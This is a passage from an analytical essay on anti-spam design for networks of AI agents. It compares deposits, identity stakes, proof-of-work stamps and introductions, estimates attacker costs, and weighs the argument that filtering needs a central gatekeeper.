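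Penalties for breaches cost honest senders nothing unless someone wrongly finds them in breach. A Waku node can prove mathematically that a member sent too many messages, but nobody can prove that a message was unwelcome. Xiong and colleagues suggest that agents could lose a stake after a successful dispute, but someone would have to decide the dispute. Using an independent evaluator is too expensive for messages. Ramji and colleagues note that evaluators can require a minimum of $1 per transaction, which is 100 times the typical agent payment and 400 times the assumed cost of reading a message. The recipient therefore has to judge messages and will sometimes be wrong.

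*When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) simulated the effect of spam-filter mistakes. Senders with a good record had to attach a stamp to each email that took ten seconds to compute. Once a filter flagged an email as spam, the sender's next 14 emails needed stamps that took 350 seconds each. A filter that caught 99% of spam made spammers spend an average of 349 seconds per email. But if it also wrongly flagged 1% of honest email, honest senders spent an average of 52 seconds per email, about five times as long as intended. Newcomers also started with 350-second stamps, so their first 14 emails would take about 82 minutes. A reputation penalty should therefore be small or brief, especially for senders with little history.

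### Where control can return

Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* argues that attempts to decentralize a system often just move control elsewhere, such as to its governance or software. Nottingham suggests asking how hard it is for users to switch providers or use several at once.

Payment companies and credential issuers do fairly well on this test, because recipients can accept several of each. Recipients on Nostr can listen to more relays, and site owners can change Cloudflare's settings. But these options help an excluded sender only if recipients use them, and many people never change the defaults.

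A registry with an owner is harder to avoid. If the owner of Waku's contract keeps a sender out, a single recipient who wants its messages can't let it back in, because the nodes in between will drop them. Those nodes would all have to move to a copy of the contract. XMTP's council has similar power as long as it approves every node operator, and AgentValve's founders decide how much trust is available to new sellers. TraceRank's operator has less power, because a competitor can calculate different scores from the same public payments. The same is true of anyone who publishes scores based on ERC-8004 or Anduin.

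Private filtering data is the hardest to replace. A rival can't copy the spam reports of Gmail's users, and people who leave Gmail give up a filter that learned from them. Goodmail and AOL could charge for access to inboxes that senders couldn't reach any other way. Hashcash and Lightning's local scores give no one comparable control, although whoever writes the most popular software can influence the defaults.

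### Projects that combine several defences

*ClawXiv* (Kornai, 2026) describes a planned archive for papers that people write with AI systems. The archive would list a paper if an author already listed there signed a statement vouching for it. An author who knew nobody there could instead compute a stamp, which would take about an hour of processor time. Kornai expects that amount of computation to be negligible for scholars but prohibitive for bulk spammers. The tools for preparing and signing papers already work, but the vouching and the stamps are still only planned.

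At the computing price assumed earlier, the stamp would cost 3.6 cents. A model priced at $5 per million tokens would write a 10,000-word paper for about seven cents, so the stamp would raise the cost of a generated paper by only about half. The vouching rule could make spam cheaper still because, as described, it doesn't limit how many papers one author can vouch for. A spammer could compute one stamp, get one paper listed and then vouch for a thousand more. Limiting the number of vouches, and lowering the limit after each bad one, would fix this. Kornai also plans several independent indexes, so an author rejected by one could try another.

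Telegram already lets users charge strangers for messages while contacts write for free. Its developer guide, *paid messages*, explains that users can also exempt particular senders and refund payments. Telegram caps the price and takes a commission. Its announcement, *Star Messages, Pinned Gifts, Verification Platform 2.0, and More*, says that charging in private chats requires a Premium subscription. Recipients set the price, as with an attention bond, but one company runs the accounts, the currency and the network, so people whose accounts Telegram closes can't pay to reach anyone there.

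LXMF, a messaging system in which different operators run the relay nodes, uses proof of work instead of money. Each operator can set how much work a message needs to pass through its node. In Sideband, an app for the system, recipients can also set their own requirement, and the app automatically gives trusted contacts tickets that exempt them. In *will spammers early adopt hashcash?*, Laurie (2004) quotes an exchange in which Back predicted that email users would prefer a similar system, CAMRAM, which requires a large proof of work only for introductions, if spammers had enough stolen computers.

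*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites rate-limit unidentified agents instead of blocking them, and give more access to agents that authenticate. Each publisher would choose its own limits. But a crawler that switches to a new residential IP address every few requests, like those that crawled kernel.org, would get a new anonymous allowance with each address.

### A combined design for agents

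A network of agents could combine the strongest parts of these schemes. Suppose each recipient's software follows four rules:

1. **Contacts write for free.** Each can send up to 20 messages a day until it sends something unwelcome.
2. **Strangers attach a deposit.** The recipient chooses the amount, here ten cents, and keeps it if the message is unwelcome. If it can't read every message, it picks at random among those with a deposit.
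3. **Each identity has a stake and a daily limit.** A $10 stake, locked up for at least 30 days, allows 100 first messages a day. The sender signs and numbers them from 1 to 100. Recipients post the numbers to a public log, and two different messages with the same number prove a breach, which costs the sender its stake. A recipient reads only one first message from each identity.
4. **Introductions reduce the deposit.** A stranger introduced by one of the recipient's contacts puts up two cents instead of ten. Each contact can have five such strangers waiting for a verdict, and loses one of the five places whenever a message is unwelcome.

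The fourth rule should count only a sender's record with messages. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) simulated agents that earned trust in one skill and exploited it in another. The only one of the four tested defences that worked was to ignore an agent's other skills until it had done at least one task in the skill that mattered. A contact should therefore introduce only senders whose messages it has read, however good they are at market research. An attacker who fools a contact will then save at most 40 cents on its five places.

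Nobody has tested this combination. The table shows how it would work on paper against the four attackers, and for an honest newcomer.

| Sender | What it puts up | What it loses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk sender writing to 100,000 agents in a day | $10,000 in deposits and $10,000 in stakes | $9,541 | Needs one $20 sale per 210 messages |
| Rich rival trying to hide a plumber's customers | $49.50 a day in deposits, and $148,500 in stakes after a month | About $70 a day | Fails if the plumber can pay for more reading |
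| Thief who controls 1,000 agents | Other people's money | Nothing | Reaches 100,000 strangers once, and the victims' contacts for free |
| 77,508 iLands agents, each writing once a month | Ten cents per message | At most ten cents each | Most can afford to continue |
| Newcomer with $2 who needs a plumber | $1.90 and an hour of computing | About 13 cents | Reaches 19 plumbers on the first day |

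#### The bulk sender and the rich rival

Deposits account for almost all of the bulk sender's losses. Interest on its 1,000 stakes is only $41 for the month. A patient spammer could instead use ten identities for 100 days.

The stakes matter more against the rival. Suppose the plumber's agent reads 50 strangers' messages a day, five of them from real customers. To hide nine-tenths of those customers, the rival must send 495 messages a day. Each identity works only once on this plumber, so the rival needs 495 new ones daily and has 14,850 stakes locked up after a month. The plumber can defeat the attack by reading all 500 messages for $1.25, which the forfeited deposits easily cover.

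An attacker who wants to hijack agents may still profit, because each message in the earlier example was worth 20 cents. A 25-cent deposit would turn that profit into a loss, but attackers can choose victims with more money. Limits on what an agent may spend without its owner's approval are a better defence.

#### The thief

Suppose a thief steals 1,000 agents, each with $10 in its wallet and 20 contacts. If a message to a stranger costs 10 cents, the thief can send 100 from each agent before the money runs out, whereas computers that make proof-of-work stamps can keep sending indefinitely. But the thief can also send malicious messages for free to the agents' 20,000 contacts, who trust them.

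If the rest of the design worked, attackers would probably break into accounts and write to their owners' contacts. Hearn says that some spammers began doing this around 2010, after Gmail had made older methods unprofitable. A dedicated team at Google spent about two and a half years defeating them. The combined design has no such team and can limit the damage only by capping messages from contacts and withdrawing free access after the first bad message.

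#### The crowd

The stakes and daily limits have little effect on the iLands agents, since each writes only once a month. An agent that hopes to make a $20 sale can afford a ten-cent deposit if more than one message in 200 succeeds. Recipients like Jeff Sebo would have to ask for a larger deposit to deter most of these agents. A $2 deposit would do so, since one message in ten would have to succeed.

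A $2 deposit would also deter honest people with little money, who could cover only one message at a time. Popular recipients could ask for a smaller deposit from people introduced by a contact, but that would favour the well connected. The design leaves this tradeoff to each recipient.

#### The newcomer

Someone with $2 can't afford the $10 stake, so the design needs an alternative. ClawXiv's hour of computing would work. The hour costs about 3.6 cents, nearly as much as the four cents of interest that a rich spammer pays to lock up a stake for a month, so allowing it would do little to help them. People who steal computing power would benefit more, since a thousand stolen computers could create 24,000 identities a day. Each identity could be limited to 20 first messages a day, and every message would still need a deposit.

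With transfer fees of 0.1 cents each way, the newcomer can write to 19 plumbers at once. If 5% of them keep the deposit, the newcomer will lose about 13 cents. If the plumbers answer within a day, it can reuse the refunds and reach a hundred plumbers in about a week. But if half of the listed plumbers are fakes that keep every deposit, the first 19 requests will cost about $1.

Some newcomers have no way to pay online. Recipients could reserve a few reads a day for messages without a deposit, chosen by a cheap model. In one simulation by Sreedhar and colleagues, a filter with 89% accuracy reached about half of the relevant agents under heavy spam. The simulated spammers didn't try to fool the filter, as real ones would.

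### The argument for a gatekeeper

Hearn, who worked at Google for over seven years, makes the most detailed argument that good filtering needs central control. Gmail's filter needed access to wanted mail as well as spam to correct its mistakes. It also had to learn extremely fast, because spammers could get ahead of a filter whose scores took even three minutes to settle. Google had to police its own accounts, because spammers signed up and marked their own messages as "not spam". It kept many of the filter's criteria secret so that spammers wouldn't know what to change. Hearn doubted that anyone could build such a system without tight control.

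Nottingham's account of email strengthens the argument. Anyone may still run a mail server, but defences against spam made this so difficult that people handed the job to large companies. The combined design could have the same effect. An agent's owner would need a wallet, a stake, access to the log and a record of contacts, and many owners would pay a provider to manage them all. A provider with millions of customers would see most of the traffic, filter it better and attract more customers. It could then reject messages from everyone else's agents, as a large mail provider can today. On this view, a network will have either a gatekeeper designed with rules and appeals or one that emerges by accident.

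The argument is convincing for filters that depend on reputation, but deposits need much less information. A recipient doesn't have to know what a stranger sent to other people before asking for ten cents. If too many agents write to Sebo, he can raise his price, which gives each agent a reason to send fewer messages even though nobody has counted them all. Gmail had no such price, so it had to work out from everyone's mail which senders to trust.

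Hearn's own evidence also suggests that much of spam filtering doesn't require reading messages. In a message a week earlier about Google's plans for end-to-end encryption, Hearn (2014) had estimated that the reputations of the sender's IP address and of the web domains in a message's links could together catch perhaps 90% of spam. These signals work because addresses and domains cost money to replace. Someone still has to collect those reputations, but stakes and deposits also make an identity with a bad reputation expensive to replace.

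Hearn's *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* describes Gmail's filter, then suggests alternatives for new networks. Senders could destroy some bitcoin to create an anonymous identity, and a few volunteers could read its first messages before others received them. Established senders could also countersign a newcomer's mail. Perrin's *Spam-resistance of different systems* (2014) questions whether systems unlike email need filters that read content, citing encrypted services such as Apple's iMessage. These services are weak evidence that an open network could do without such filters, because Apple controls iMessage accounts and can close them.

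Large providers have the clearest advantage in protecting accounts from theft. Most owners can't monitor their agents for break-ins around the clock, so many will sensibly choose a big host that can. Such a host becomes a gatekeeper if its customers' agents stop accepting messages from agents hosted elsewhere. To prevent that, owners would need to control their agents' rules for messages from strangers and be able to take their contacts and records when they leave.
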